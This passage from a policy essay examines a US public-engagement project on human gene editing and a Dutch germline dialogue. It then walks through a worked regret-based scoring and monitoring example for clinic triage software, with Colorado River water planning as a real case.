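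The review found many calls for public engagement but few attempts at it, and most of those were opinion polls. Nelson and Selin cite a review of 15 opinion studies from 2015 to 2019. Only one study asked people about their own priorities and concerns, and the rest asked whether they accepted a particular use of gene editing. Foresight was also limited. Ethicists typically imagined one patient and one treatment, without considering the treatment's cost, who else could get it or how it came to exist.

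The team then interviewed experts in biology, ethics, law, policy and industry from the United States and Western Europe, choosing people who were influential in the debate. Two researchers spoke to each expert for an hour in 2019 or 2020. Quach and colleagues count 31 interviews, but the number in the project's journal articles is 30.

The team drew more than 70 drivers from the interviews and the literature and asked experts to rank them. The experts ranked the spread of editing tools first, growing distrust of experts and elite institutions second, and unauthorised players and rogue actors third. The rest of the top ten were eugenics, geopolitical competition, the military, venture capital in health care, differences between countries' rules, nationalism and authoritarianism, and unequal access to health care. How well gene editing will work was not in the top ten, so the experts evidently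 thought its future depended more on who would control it. This view shaped the scenarios.

### Four futures for 2040

The two-day scenario workshop met online because of the pandemic. Selin (2023), who led this part of the work, describes the procedure in detail. It was a version of the two-by-two grid. Participants received a deck of 52 driver cards beforehand, fewer than the 70 in the main report, and chose those they found most surprising, dangerous or hopeful. The facilitators first asked everybody to design an ideal 2040, so that people could state their wishes before the facilitators explained that the scenarios would be about what might happen.

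Participants voted on which drivers were most important and most uncertain. The facilitators proposed several pairs of axes, and the group debated which pair would produce the most varied futures. They chose one axis for whether power over gene editing would be concentrated or distributed, and another for whether private or public interests would drive its development.

| | Private interests drive development | Public interest drives development |
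|---|---|---|
| **Many actors hold power** | Wild Frontier | Slow and Steady |
| **Few actors hold power** | Winner Takes All | Safety First |

Small groups then worked out how each world could come about. They built timelines of social, technical, economic, environmental and political events and wrote newspaper headlines for 2020, 2030 and 2040. Afterwards, the research team turned the notes into stories and asked some participants to check them.

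In the Wild Frontier scenario, companies sell gene editing under patchy local rules. People disagree about what counts as science and learn about editing mostly from advertising. Treatments are easy to find, but many are fake, and the most effective ones are extremely expensive.

In the Slow and Steady scenario, there is a moratorium on germline editing and an international campaign against diseases caused by a single gene. Countries cooperate to direct treatments to where they are most needed. The public understands the science better because experts and citizens meet regularly, although some disaffected people spread disinformation.

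Safety First begins with a series of catastrophes after scientists use CRISPR with little regulation. A public backlash leads to heavy controls, and groups of countries set their own priorities. Patients whose condition is not on their country's list can get treatment only if they have the money to travel.

In Winner Takes All, technology firms respond to public anger in the early 2020s by taking on more social responsibility, and they create so many jobs that governments let them regulate themselves. They merge with medical and genomics companies and rapidly develop gene editing for the rich, which everyone else hears about through social media.

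Quach and colleagues say that the writers used hyperbole to sharpen the differences between these stories. Exaggeration gives a group of strangers something to argue about, but it also makes their reactions harder to interpret. Someone who rejects Winner Takes All may be reacting to the exaggeration and might accept a milder version of the same arrangement.

The set has two other weaknesses. First, Slow and Steady describes a world in which public engagement has worked, and the people who wrote it up run public engagement professionally. It is the most attractive of the four scenarios, at least for people who don't urgently need a cure. Second, gene editing goes ahead somewhere in every scenario, and none describes a country that decides to spend its health budget on more urgent needs.

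### Asking about health care first

For the public part of the project, the team used a method developed by Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST), a network of universities, science museums and policy groups. The method is a form of participatory technology assessment, in which informed lay people help appraise a technology in structured forums. Organisers first frame the problem using expert views and focus groups of lay people. They then hold day-long forums, usually with 80 to 100 participants at each site, where every session consists of a short briefing, a small-table discussion and written answers. Finally, they show preliminary results to experts and officials, who suggest what to analyse in more depth. ECAST adapted the forums from World Wide Views, a format of the Danish Board of Technology.

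The focus groups met online on two consecutive Saturdays in December 2020. Recruitment advertisements on Craigslist, a website for classified notices, mentioned health care and innovation but not gene editing. The team selected 44 people, and 30 attended at least one day. On the first Saturday, groups of four to six discussed their experience of the American health system and chose their top five priorities for improving it. Access, cost and equity came up repeatedly. The team announced only at the end of the day that the next session would be about gene editing.

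On the second Saturday, participants watched a video about the technology and considered the views of fictional characters, including an advocate of enhancement and a disability rights activist. They listed their worries, which included weapons, unintended consequences and wider class and racial divisions. The organisers then asked participants whether gene editing fitted into the five priorities from the week before.

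None of the six groups saw human gene editing as a priority for improving the health care system. Some thought it could be one choice within that system. One group wrote, "People suffer and die from treatable diseases now due to lack of access."

This result is small, and six groups can't represent a country. The test was demanding, though, because a new item has to be very impressive to displace something a group chose a week earlier. An exercise that opened with gene editing, as most opinion polls on the subject do, could not have produced this result.

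The forums asked the open question only in a limited form. They began with 40 minutes on participants' experience of medical technologies, but everyone had already received a 22-page booklet about gene editing and knew that was the day's topic. Later, 85.5 per cent voted for research to go ahead. The two findings are compatible, since a person can approve of research and still think that affordable clinics matter more. But an official who saw only the forum vote could easily mistake it for a demand to spend money on gene editing.

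### Six hours at a small table

The team held forums at science museums in Boston, Phoenix and Waco, Texas, and one online for people across the country. Altogether, 150 people took part. The Boston museum had already tested the materials on focus groups from June to August 2021. It had also recruited a Deaf woman, an Indigenous woman and a Black community leader to correct the characters whose stories participants would read.

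CSPO's *PGET Forum Materials* includes the full six-hour timetable. After the opening session, participants spent 55 minutes on gene editing and its uses, 45 minutes on possible futures, 75 minutes on how society should make decisions about the technology, and 30 minutes on hopes and concerns. Tables of five to seven people each had a trained facilitator. The in-person forum took one day, and the online forum took place over two.

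Each table discussed only one of the four futures, because the organisers thought people already had a lot to absorb. The booklet contained all four, and the tables reported to one another afterwards. This was a sensible compromise, but it means we can't tell from the forums which future people would have preferred after examining them all with equal care.

The facilitators asked what was good and bad about the scenario, and for whom. For all four scenarios, participants said that some people would benefit and others would be left out. This was expected for three of them, because their written descriptions mention high prices or treatment for those who can afford it. The fourth, Slow and Steady, describes fair access across the world, but its readers listed fair access as an advantage and unequal access as a disadvantage.

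The organisers may have encouraged this doubt. CSPO's *Background Information for Framing Our Biological Futures* (2021), the booklet that participants received, stated that the wealthiest would probably benefit most, and perhaps be the only ones to benefit. But the focus groups had put cost and access at the top of their lists before anyone mentioned gene editing to them, so the concern probably did not come from the booklet alone.

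Rewriting the scenarios for the public also introduced a subtler change. In Selin's version of Safety First, regulation leads to a "coordinated" patchwork of expert centres, but on the card that participants read, the centres are "uncoordinated". Participants then listed the lack of global oversight as a disadvantage of this future. The change may have mattered little, since both versions say that no global system of governance exists, but it is a good reason to have someone compare the public text with the original line by line.

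### The surveys before and after

Participants rated five statements about gene editing at the start and end of the forum, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as neutral. Each cell below shows the average rating before and after the forum.

| Statement | Boston (41 people) | Waco (31) | Phoenix (51) | Online (24, except where shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering traits such as hair or eye colour is acceptable | 2.46 → 2.17 | 3.06 → 2.32 | 2.86 → 2.45 | 4.00 → 2.93 |
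| Enhancing functions such as strength or vision is acceptable | 3.88 → 2.90 | 3.68 → 2.84 | 3.55 → 2.90 | 4.71 → 5.14 (14 people) |
| Enhancing cognition, such as intelligence, is acceptable | 3.80 → 2.54 | 3.61 → 2.65 | 3.55 → 2.76 | 4.67 → 4.71 |
| Gene editing will become a common medical treatment | 5.68 → 5.85 | 5.81 → 5.94 | 5.80 → 6.12 | 5.71 → 6.21 |
| Gene editing research should be regulated | 6.37 → 6.56 | 6.06 → 6.06 | 6.31 → 6.55 | 5.21 → 6.51 (14 people) |

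People who attended in person became clearly less willing to accept enhancement. In Boston, acceptance of cognitive enhancement fell from just below neutral to plain disagreement, and it fell somewhat less in Waco and Phoenix. Participants everywhere became a little more convinced that gene editing would become common. Support for regulation was already so high at the museums that it had little room to rise.

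The online group's views on cognitive enhancement barely changed. Quach and colleagues describe the change from 4.67 to 4.71 as a shift towards agreement, but among 24 people, one person moving up one point would produce it. The number of online respondents also changes from 24 to 14 between questions without explanation. The average of 2.93 for hair and eye colour could come from 14 whole-number answers but not from 24.

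Other parts of the results also need care. Quach and colleagues write that participants at first tended to agree with altering hair or eye colour, but the averages at all three museums started well below neutral. They also write that a majority rejected leaving complex scientific decisions to experts alone, but their chart shows about 45 per cent rejecting the idea, 39 per cent agreeing with it and the rest neutral. The chart also adds up to 174 answers, although only 150 people came. They called the results preliminary, and the figures are too uncertain to quote to two decimal places.

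The project can't show why people at the museums changed their minds, because it had no comparison group that answered the same surveys without attending a forum. Discussion may have made them think harder, but the booklet alone might have produced the change. Nearly all of the thirteen broader considerations it sets out, from consent to fake treatments, are mainly worries, although an outside committee had checked the booklet for balance. After a day with a friendly facilitator, people may also give the answers they think a responsible citizen should give. The scenarios took up less than an hour of the day, so the surveys provide very little evidence about their effect in particular.

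The team built one comparison into the forums by giving each table one of two sets of character cards, so that the researchers could see whether some topics came up only because a card had raised them. The check was clever and easy to run, but Quach and colleagues do not report what it showed.

The difference between the museums and the online forum has several possible causes that cannot be separated. Recruiting through museum mailing lists had brought in too many liberals, so the organisers advertised for the online forum in cities that the Pew Research Center had identified as the most conservative. The online participants therefore differed from the others in where they lived and probably in their politics. They also talked through a screen and over two days.

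Even with that correction, 45 per cent of all participants called themselves liberal, 30 per cent moderate and 18 per cent conservative. A group with a different political balance might have answered differently. ECAST looks for participants from a variety of backgrounds and does not claim that they are statistically representative. Public attitudes to gene editing are also generally uncertain, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *HGE Topline Report* (2026), so a day's discussion may be more likely to change them.

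### The conditions for research

The written answers are more useful for policy than the averages because they show the conditions participants attached to their approval. Participants wanted oversight, a study of the effects on society and fair distribution of the benefits. They supported the treatment of disease with very few reservations, had more reservations about prevention and longer life, and objected most strongly to military uses and human enhancement.

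The most common concern about germline editing was that future people would have no say in a decision made about their bodies. Others worried that a harmful side effect would last for generations. Some still hoped to rid families of hereditary disease, usually after more research and regulation. People's hopes for gene editing in general were mostly about individuals, such as a better quality of life, while their fears were mostly about society, including inequality, eugenics, weapons and amateur scientists going "buckwild".

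Most participants wanted to restrict gene editing to qualified researchers. When asked who should pay for the research, 60 per cent named the NIH, more than any other funder. Participants repeatedly objected to funding from the Department of Defense and had mixed opinions on private industry. The booklet mentioned that the NIH was also paying for the forum, which may have slightly increased support for it.

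Participants also ranked seven principles for making decisions, with 1 as the most important. Transparency came first with an average rank of 2.77, followed by justice at 3.12, equity at 3.49, and autonomy. Public engagement came fifth at 4.63, ahead of enforcement and flexibility. Several participants found the ranking very difficult because they thought most of the principles mattered.

### From the forums to the recommendations

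To turn these views into policy, the team presented its findings to the governance specialists among the experts it had interviewed at the start. Together they drew up proposals, published in *Governing with public engagement* (Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues, 2024) with many of these experts as co-authors. As far as the article describes, no members of the public took part in this step. Experts had supplied the drivers and most of the scenarios, and they then decided what the public's reactions meant for policy.

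The article makes three main recommendations. Comparing each with what people said at the forums gives a mixed picture.

| Recommendation | What participants said | What the experts added |
|---|---|---|
| Continued public engagement | Most thought public participation improves policy, but they ranked it fifth of seven principles | Repeated forums about possible futures, held through museums and professional societies |
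| Harmonised and transparent governance | Transparency mattered most, and a new global body should oversee gene editing | A network of regulators, funders, journals and societies, each with some control |
| A whistleblower framework | They feared rogue researchers and expected scientists to help oversee the field | Anonymous reports to the World Health Organization, which passes serious cases to national bodies |

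The call for continued engagement has the weakest connection to the forums. About five in six participants agreed that public input leads to better decisions, but participants cared more about openness and fairness, and some wanted qualified experts to decide. Expert reports on gene editing had been calling for public engagement for years, and the proposal to hold it in museums describes what ECAST already does. Continued engagement may still be good advice. The French national ethics committee, which Barlevy and colleagues hold up as a model, must use surveys, hearings and a citizens' jury when it advises parliament on genetic technologies. French law also requires a public debate before any reform in this area.

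The call for harmonised and transparent governance more plausibly came from the public. When participants discussed who should be in charge, the most prominent theme was a new global governing body, and they wanted no single interest to dominate it. The experts kept the aim but doubted that all countries would ever agree, so they proposed that regulators in the countries active in gene editing coordinate their work, share trial data and decide together which diseases to tackle first. Funders and scientific journals would refuse work that broke the rules. Much of this, including the idea of using journals as a form of control, came from the expert interviews.

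The change may be realistic, but it gives professional societies a leading role in writing the guidelines, whereas the participants wanted any system of oversight to include people from outside the profession. Barlevy and colleagues try to make up for this by requiring the societies to consult the public. They also admit that companies and governments would have to give up the confidentiality of their data.

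The whistleblower framework addresses a fear that was common at the forums, but the experts added it, and the article does not report that any participant proposed one. The idea comes from the He Jiankui case, in which dozens of people knew or suspected what he was doing before it became public. In 2019 the law professor Henry Greely, who later took part in the scenario workshop, suggested encouraging or even requiring scientists to report concerns about colleagues' research. Two or more interviewees connected to the scandal suggested that bodies such as the FBI should do the policing, but the experts rejected this because some misconduct breaks no law.

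Barlevy and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the system against rivals, that investigations could become slow and cumbersome, and that whistleblowers would need protection from retaliation. The system also has no obvious way to handle concerns raised by the public, which is an awkward gap in a recommendation meant to reflect public values.

Some of what participants said did not reach the recommendations. They objected most strongly to military uses and enhancement, but the article proposes no limit on either. Barlevy and colleagues explain that their advice does not depend on the type of editing because participants disagreed about germline changes. But participants disagreed much less about military uses. The recommendations also omit the focus groups' view that gene editing was not a priority. The article mentions fair access as background and treats it as a larger problem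 of health systems, which is roughly the point the focus groups had made.

### Whether anybody acted

The booklet promised participants that the organisers would make their views "known to decision makers". The team presented its first findings at an hour-long public seminar on 21 March 2022, advertised in CSPO's *Framing Our Biological Futures* (2022), and planned academic articles, policy briefs and news stories. CSPO's *Future-Focused Deliberations on Human Genome Editing*, the project's results page, still describes using the findings to inform policy as a plan. Barlevy and colleagues, writing two years after the seminar, do not name any agency that had changed a rule, budget or guideline because of the project.

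The project may still have had some influence, for example if an official read the article or an expert who attended the workshop took an idea to a committee. But it began without an agency that had a decision to make and had agreed to consider the results. It therefore met the two conditions for good timing that concern the technology, but not the third, which concerns power. The main recommendations are addressed jointly to the World Health Organization, national regulators, funders and scientific societies, so no single body has to reply. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual spending bills to block federal funding for heritable gene editing, and the forums had no connection to that vote.

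A British citizens' jury on human embryo editing faced the same difficulty. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) says the jury had the potential to feed into policymaking. When the report was written, the organisers were still preparing a briefing for policymakers.

The NIH would have been the easiest agency for the American project to involve, because it paid for the work, funds gene editing research and already attaches conditions to its grants. The organisers could have asked it at the outset which of those conditions it was willing to reconsider. They could then have asked participants in Boston, Phoenix and Waco about the conditions it named, and asked the NIH to respond in writing by a fixed date.

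## Turning stated values into a governance choice

The American team learned what people in Boston, Phoenix and Waco cared about, but no official had to act on it. For a stated value to shape policy, a panel has to turn it into a criterion, a test that can show whether one policy does better than another, and score the possible policies against it. Then a named person with the power to decide has to choose one and give reasons. If any of these steps is missing, officials can praise the public's values and carry on as before.

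### From a value to a criterion

In the invented triage case, Ruth, the retired bus driver, concluded that nobody should get less care because they are bad at asking for it or because nobody at the clinic knows them. Officials can't score a policy against that conclusion, so the ministry asks what a visitor would notice in a clinic that followed it. Patients with equally urgent symptoms would wait about equally long, whether or not they play down their pain, speak the language well or recently moved to town. The ministry calls this criterion equal access and measures it by comparing waiting times.

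Ruth also set two conditions. The software must ask twice, and her mother must be able to reach a person. The ministry makes both conditions mandatory in every option that allows software and does not score them. If it scored them, a product with no staff to answer the phone could make up the lost marks by being quick.

The criterion leaves out some of what Ruth meant. Her story about the receptionist was partly about being known, which waiting times don't measure. The ministry can limit this loss by reading the criterion back to her and asking whether a clinic could score well on it and still do what she objected to.

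Other participants cared most about clinics missing dangerous illnesses, so the ministry's second criterion is health, meaning how reliably clinics catch urgent cases in time. A real exercise would probably add cost and privacy, but this example uses two criteria to keep the arithmetic short.

### Scoring the options

The ministry is considering three policies. Under an open licence, any clinic can use any product that passes a basic safety check. Under a staged licence, twenty clinics use the software first, and others may join only while the results stay within limits the ministry set beforehand. Under a five-year ban, staff continue to sort the calls.

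A panel of doctors, nurses, patients and officials imagines each policy in each of the four scenarios and scores it from 0, the worst result the panel can picture, to 100, the best. Each cell below gives the health score, then the equal access score.

| Policy | A: large gain, many suppliers | B: large gain, one supplier | C: small gain, many suppliers | D: small gain, one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
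| Open licence | 100 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 50 / 30 | 20 / 0 |
| Staged licence | 80 / 70 | 70 / 60 | 50 / 60 | 40 / 50 |
| Five-year ban | 0 / 20 | 10 / 50 | 30 / 70 | 40 / 80 |

In A, the open licence loses a few marks on access because neighbours can get different advice. In B, the price rise and the two-day failure harm the poorest clinics most. In C, patients who know the right answers get the appointments, and in D, the tool underrates older people's pain everywhere.

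The staged licence does less good in A, where most patients have to wait for the software, but in D it lets auditors find the fault in the first clinics before it spreads. Under the ban, access is unequal in A because people with money buy accurate software abroad. It is more equal in D, where little of the software is worth buying.

### Regret

The panel combines the criteria by giving each a weight. With equal weights, the open licence scores 90 in scenario A, the average of 100 and 80. The panel then calculates each policy's regret in each scenario, which is how far its score falls below that of the best available policy. In scenario D the open licence scores 10 and the best policy, the ban, scores 60, so the open licence has a regret of 50.

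| Policy | A | B | C | D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | 90, regret 0 | 50, regret 15 | 40, regret 15 | 10, regret 50 | 50 |
| Staged licence | 75, regret 15 | 65, regret 0 | 55, regret 0 | 45, regret 15 | 15 |
| Five-year ban | 10, regret 80 | 30, regret 35 | 50, regret 5 | 60, regret 0 | 80 |

The staged licence is the safest choice in the sense that its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy, although the open licence does better in future A and the ban does better in future D. Minimising the largest regret suits a minister who will have to defend her choice whichever future arrives. Ram (2012), in a thesis at the London School of Economics, combined scenarios with scoring in a similar way and converted regret into an equivalent cost, which a finance ministry may find easier to understand.

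The panel does not agree that the weights should be equal. One doctor thinks almost entirely about missed heart attacks and would give health 90 per cent of the weight, while a patients' advocate would give equal access 90 per cent. The largest regrets change as follows:

| Policy | Health 90, access 10 | Equal weights | Health 10, access 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | 26 | 50 | 74 |
| Staged licence | 19 | 15 | 27 |
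| Five-year ban | 96 | 80 | 64 |

The staged licence is still the safest option, or tied for safest, however the weight is split between health and access. If *w* is the share given to health, the largest regret is 80 − 60*w* for the open licence and 60 + 40*w* for the ban. For the staged licence it is the larger of 10 + 10*w* and 30 − 30*w*. The open licence matches the staged licence only when *w* is 1, where access has no weight and both have a largest regret of 20. The panel therefore does not need to settle the dispute between the doctor and the advocate.

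The staged licence has only a small advantage at the doctor's weights, though. If the panel had scored it 70 instead of 80 for health in A, its largest regret would be 28, and the open licence would be safer.

### Where a forecast would matter

The regret calculation ignores how likely each of the four futures is. A forecaster might reasonably object that this lets a scenario hardly anyone expects determine the choice. Suppose scenario A has probability *p*, and B, C and D are equally likely. At equal weights, the open licence has an expected score of 90*p* + 33.3(1 − *p*), and the staged licence has 75*p* + 55(1 − *p*). The open licence has the higher expected score when *p* is above about 59 per cent.

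The ministry can use this line to decide whether a forecast is worth paying for. If every credible forecaster puts scenario A between 10 and 40 per cent, a better estimate can't change the decision, and the ministry can spend the money on audits. If the estimates run from 45 to 75 per cent, a better estimate could change the policy, so a careful forecast is worth having.

The line falls to about 27 per cent at the doctor's weights and rises to about 77 per cent at the advocate's. If forecasters settle on 50 per cent, the two should now recommend different licences, so the panel can no longer leave their dispute unresolved. The line also depends on treating B, C and D as equally likely. If the panel ruled out D, the line at equal weights would drop to 50 per cent.

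Even above the line, a minister may prefer the staged licence. With A at 65 per cent, the open licence has the higher expected score, but there is still a nearly 12 per cent chance that D comes true and leaves her with a regret of 50. Whether to take that chance with other people's health is a question of values that the forecaster can't answer for her.

### What the numbers hide

By the time the table reaches the minister, it no longer shows who assigned the scores. A nurse on the panel notices that the ban's health score ranges from 0 in future A to 40 in future D, even though the same staff would be answering the same phones in all four futures. The panel had marked the ban down for missing good software, a loss the regret calculation already counts. Giving the ban 40 for health in every future cuts its largest regret from 80 to 60 and leaves the other two policies' regrets unchanged.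 The mistake did no harm here, but nobody outside the panel could have found it from a table of averages.

Members should therefore score alone first and write down a reason for each number, and the ministry should publish the individual scores with each member's role. It can then rerun the calculation using only the patients' scores or only the doctors', and say so if the safest policy changes.

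The list of options matters as much as the scores. If someone adds a policy of hiring more nurses, and the panel gives it 75 in every future at equal weights, hiring nurses becomes the safest choice, with a largest regret of 15. The staged licence's largest regret doubles to 30, although nothing about the licence has changed. A panel that considered only software would miss this option. This is another reason to ask the public the open question, because people who are free to talk about nurses will put them on the list.

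An analysis can leave out a criterion without readers noticing. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* compares allowing self-driving cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions tested, and under some it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths. This result is unusually robust, but the study measures only deaths. Someone who also cares about which road users die, or whether they agreed to share the road with the cars, would need another criterion.

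A score can also depend on whether a policy is carried out as promised. The staged licence scores 45 in D only if auditors check for faults and the ministry stops the expansion when they find one. Such a licence therefore needs triggers, which are events fixed in advance that set off a review. Without them, the staged licence in D is a slower open licence. If it scored 20 and 0 there, its largest regret would be 50, the same as the open licence's.

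For these reasons, the minister should sign the decision herself rather than let the table replace her judgement. Her statement can be short, but it should include the policy she chose, the scores and weights she relied on, and the value her choice serves less well. If she rejects the panel's advice, she should say which number she disagrees with.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making applies the same reasoning to hundreds or thousands of futures instead of four, with a computer model in place of the panel's table. RAND (2003), an American research institute, set out the approach in a book on whether thinking 25, 50 or 100 years ahead could be of practical use in today's policy debates.

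*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that starts with a proposed policy, whereas analysts usually start with a best estimate of the future and look for the policy that suits it. The analysts test the proposed policy against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. Decision-makers consider those conditions and what the alternatives would cost, then the analysts revise the policy to address the failures and repeat the process.

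One published application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in the south-western United States and north-western Mexico. For a study completed in 2012, analysts combined records and projections of the river's flow with six assumptions about demand and two about how the dams would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. They tested the existing management rules in each one. Supplies to Arizona, California and Nevada became unreliable when the long-term flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million, conditions that had already occurred in the historical record. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

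The analysts then tested packages of desalination, water recycling and conservation. They measured regret as the extra water a strategy would have needed to keep the level of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, at 1,000 feet. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once did badly in wet ones. Strategies that added measures as conditions worsened had more balanced regrets, as the staged licence did. Follow-up work also found a threshold similar to the one at 59 per cent. If managers thought the chance of a severe decline in flow was about 30 per cent, none of the listed measures was likely to be enough, and they would have to consider larger changes such as water pricing and markets.

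The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, used the method again when its operating rules were due to expire in 2026. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) tested the alternatives in 400 futures without assigning probabilities to those futures. The agency chose this approach because probability projections in earlier plans had not conveyed the real danger, which contributed to weak protection against the drought. It found that no set of rules could do best at protecting reservoir levels, limiting cuts to water users and generating electricity at the same time. If the coming years are critically dry, even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs.

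Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes the same approach for the most advanced AI systems, where companies and governments cannot agree on how likely the worst outcomes are. He argues that policies built on contested forecasts tend to end in gridlock or overconfidence. The case for using the approach in AI so far rests on an analogy with water management, which has the large advantage of good river models.

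### When values conflict outright

The doctor and the advocate both cared about health and access and disagreed only about how much each should count. Lempert's *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* recommends starting with a wide range of ethical views, finding which ones change the ranking of the options, and seeking agreement on actions that do well under most of them. The weights table did this on a small scale, and the process will show that some disputes don't affect the choice.

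Some people refuse to trade one value for another. A participant may hold that no number of extra lives saved justifies a system that treats old people worse. Giving access 90 per cent of the weight misstates her view, because a large enough gain in health would still outweigh it. The panel can represent her view better as a minimum score, or floor. If no policy may score below 50 for equal access in any scenario, the open licence fails in B, C and D, the ban fails in A, and the staged licence just passes. A floor of 60 would rule out all three policies, and the panel would have to tell her that.

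Floors can also contradict each other. One patient may insist that everyone has a right to software that could save their life, and another that no machine should ever decide who sees a doctor. Before choosing between them, the panel should try to change the options. For example, clinics could let each caller choose between the software and a nurse, although this would cost money and callers who chose the nurse might wait longer. If no such option exists, the choice is political, and more analysis will only delay it.

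After more than four years of talks, the seven Colorado River states still could not agree on long-term operating rules, even though the Bureau of Reclamation had built a web tool with which anyone could design and test them. The bureau therefore proposed a ten-year framework in which officials write the detailed rules for about two years at a time and give priority to any agreement the states reach later. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the framework and the first set of rules on 21 August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026). Lake Powell and Lake Mead had both reached record lows in the preceding weeks.

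The decision had a named owner and a date, and it applied for only a short time, which makes it easier to challenge or correct. It did not end the conflict. von Kaenel (2026), in *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows*, reports that it puts the immediate burden on Arizona, California and Nevada and sets up a possible legal fight between states. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that combining this kind of analysis with public deliberation can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. The Colorado River states had plenty of analysis and deliberation. The analysis showed where each set of rules would fail, but it couldn't settle who should get less water.

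### Where the Dutch chain broke

Dutch officials had a record of the public's values on human germline editing but made little use of it. Van der Weij, Bührman and colleagues (2025) studied Dutch policy on the technology in *Towards societal alignment in the governance of human germline genome editing*. They read laws and policy documents and interviewed 13 people, mostly researchers and doctors but also two bioethicists and two research funders.

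The Dutch Embryo Act, in force since 2002, bans creating embryos for research. A committee of experts evaluates the Act about every five years. In 2019 and 2020, a national DNA Dialogue asked citizens about germline editing. They generally accepted it only under strict conditions, to prevent severe disease and not to improve healthy people. The committee cited the Dialogue in its 2021 evaluation and recommended lifting the ban under certain conditions. It did not say what difference the Dialogue had made to that advice.

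Unlike the American forums, the Dutch Dialogue had an official audience, with a legal task and a regular timetable. Van der Weij and colleagues found weaknesses in foresight, which scientists dominated, and in engagement, which often meant informing people and hearing them out. They saw the most room for improvement in integration. In the triage case, this would be like the committee hearing Ruth but not turning what she said into a criterion for judging its options. In the Dialogue, citizens would allow editing only for severe conditions, but that can't guide policy until somebody decides which conditions count as severe. In 2024 the Council of State, which advises the government and parliament on legislation, criticised the supporters of a bill to lift the ban for not discussing such concerns.

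Many objections to research embryos came from a fear of where the research would lead, including to germline editing. The committee thought this fear was relevant to whether the country should allow those techniques later, but not to whether scientists may create embryos now, so it set the fear aside. That distinction is reasonable, but it in effect excluded the citizens' main argument, since they had objected to the research partly because it could lead to use in patients. The committee also warned that people may treat a dialogue as a kind of referendum and forget the legislator's own responsibility. It could have respected that responsibility and still explained how it had weighed the objection.

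Nobody was clearly responsible for carrying the Dialogue's results into law, research programmes or funding rules. All the interviewees wanted public values to count, but several did not know how to make that happen. Leaving this to the interviewees would also have changed the criteria for judging germline editing. They gave reproductive autonomy and scientific progress as reasons for accepting it, while participants in the Dialogue stressed the autonomy of the future child and the protection of early human life.

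van der Weij and colleagues recommend making public engagement a fixed part of every evaluation of the Act, and requiring the committee to state how its advice relates to public values and how it weighed them. They suggest multi-criteria decision analysis, the family of methods to which the triage table belongs. Weights would not reconcile someone who believes that an embryo must never be made for research with someone who does not, but they would show which view had prevailed.

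The study included no interviews with politicians, and it came from a consortium that organises public dialogues on germline editing, so the researchers have an interest in such dialogues being taken into account. But their main finding does not depend on the interviews, because the Dialogue's results and the committee's evaluation are both public and anyone can look for a step connecting them.

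## Watching for change and revising the policy

The Dutch Embryo Act is evaluated about every five years, more often than most laws. A fixed timetable gives officials a regular occasion to change their minds, but it doesn't specify what they should look for between evaluations. In the Dutch case, nobody was responsible for acting on what citizens had said.

A policy chosen under uncertainty needs more than a timetable, because the people who chose it will know more in a few years about which future they are in. The triage ministry can roughly estimate the value of that knowledge. Its staged licence fell 15 points short of the best policy in scenarios A and D. If it becomes clear after three years which scenario is coming true, and the ministry switches to the best policy for it, the average shortfall over ten years drops from 15 points to 4.5. This assumes that switching is effortless, which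 it rarely is, and Collingridge warned that it gets harder every year. The plan therefore has to help the ministry notice early which scenario is unfolding and keep the policy easy to change.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) calls this approach "monitor-and-adapt" and finds it in American defence planning, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach for the most capable AI systems, on the grounds that sound public governance can't depend on a single forecast of progress through 2030.

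### Writing the plan

The plan starts with indicators, which are things the ministry can observe that would look different in one scenario than in another. The number of clinics using triage software is easy to count and nearly useless, because it rises in all four stories. These would work better:

| Scenario | Early signs | Where the ministry would find them |
|---|---|---|
| A: large gain, many suppliers | Software misses about half as many urgent cases as staff; products give the same test caller different advice | Hospital records; monthly test calls |
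| B: large gain, one supplier | Misses fall as in A, but hospitals sign exclusive deals for their records | Contracts |
| C: small gain, many suppliers | Misses barely fall; callers ring back and change their answers | Hospital records; call logs |
| D: small gain, one supplier | Misses barely fall; older patients get lower urgency ratings than younger ones with the same diagnosis | Hospital records matched to calls |

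The best indicators appear long before the harm. In scenario B, the hospitals sign the exclusive deal in 2028 and the firm doubles its price in 2033, so an official who reads contracts has five years' more notice than one who watches prices.

A trigger specifies what will happen if an indicator reaches a certain level. The ministry has to set it in advance, because by the time the indicator looks bad, clinics will have let staff go, ministers will have praised the software, and everyone involved will have a reason to explain the result away.

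Suppose staff miss 4 urgent cases in 100, and the ministry wants more clinics to join only if the software misses about 2. Twenty clinics with ten urgent calls a month each would handle 600 in a quarter. Good software would miss about 12 of them, and software no better than staff would miss about 24. The ministry could set the threshold for halting expansion at 19 missed cases in a quarter. By chance alone, good software would reach that threshold in about 4 quarters out of 100, and software no better than staff would stay below it in about one quarter in eight. If the ministry requires two acceptable quarters in a row, software no better than staff has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing. This requirement adds three months' delay and has a 7 per cent chance of holding up good software.

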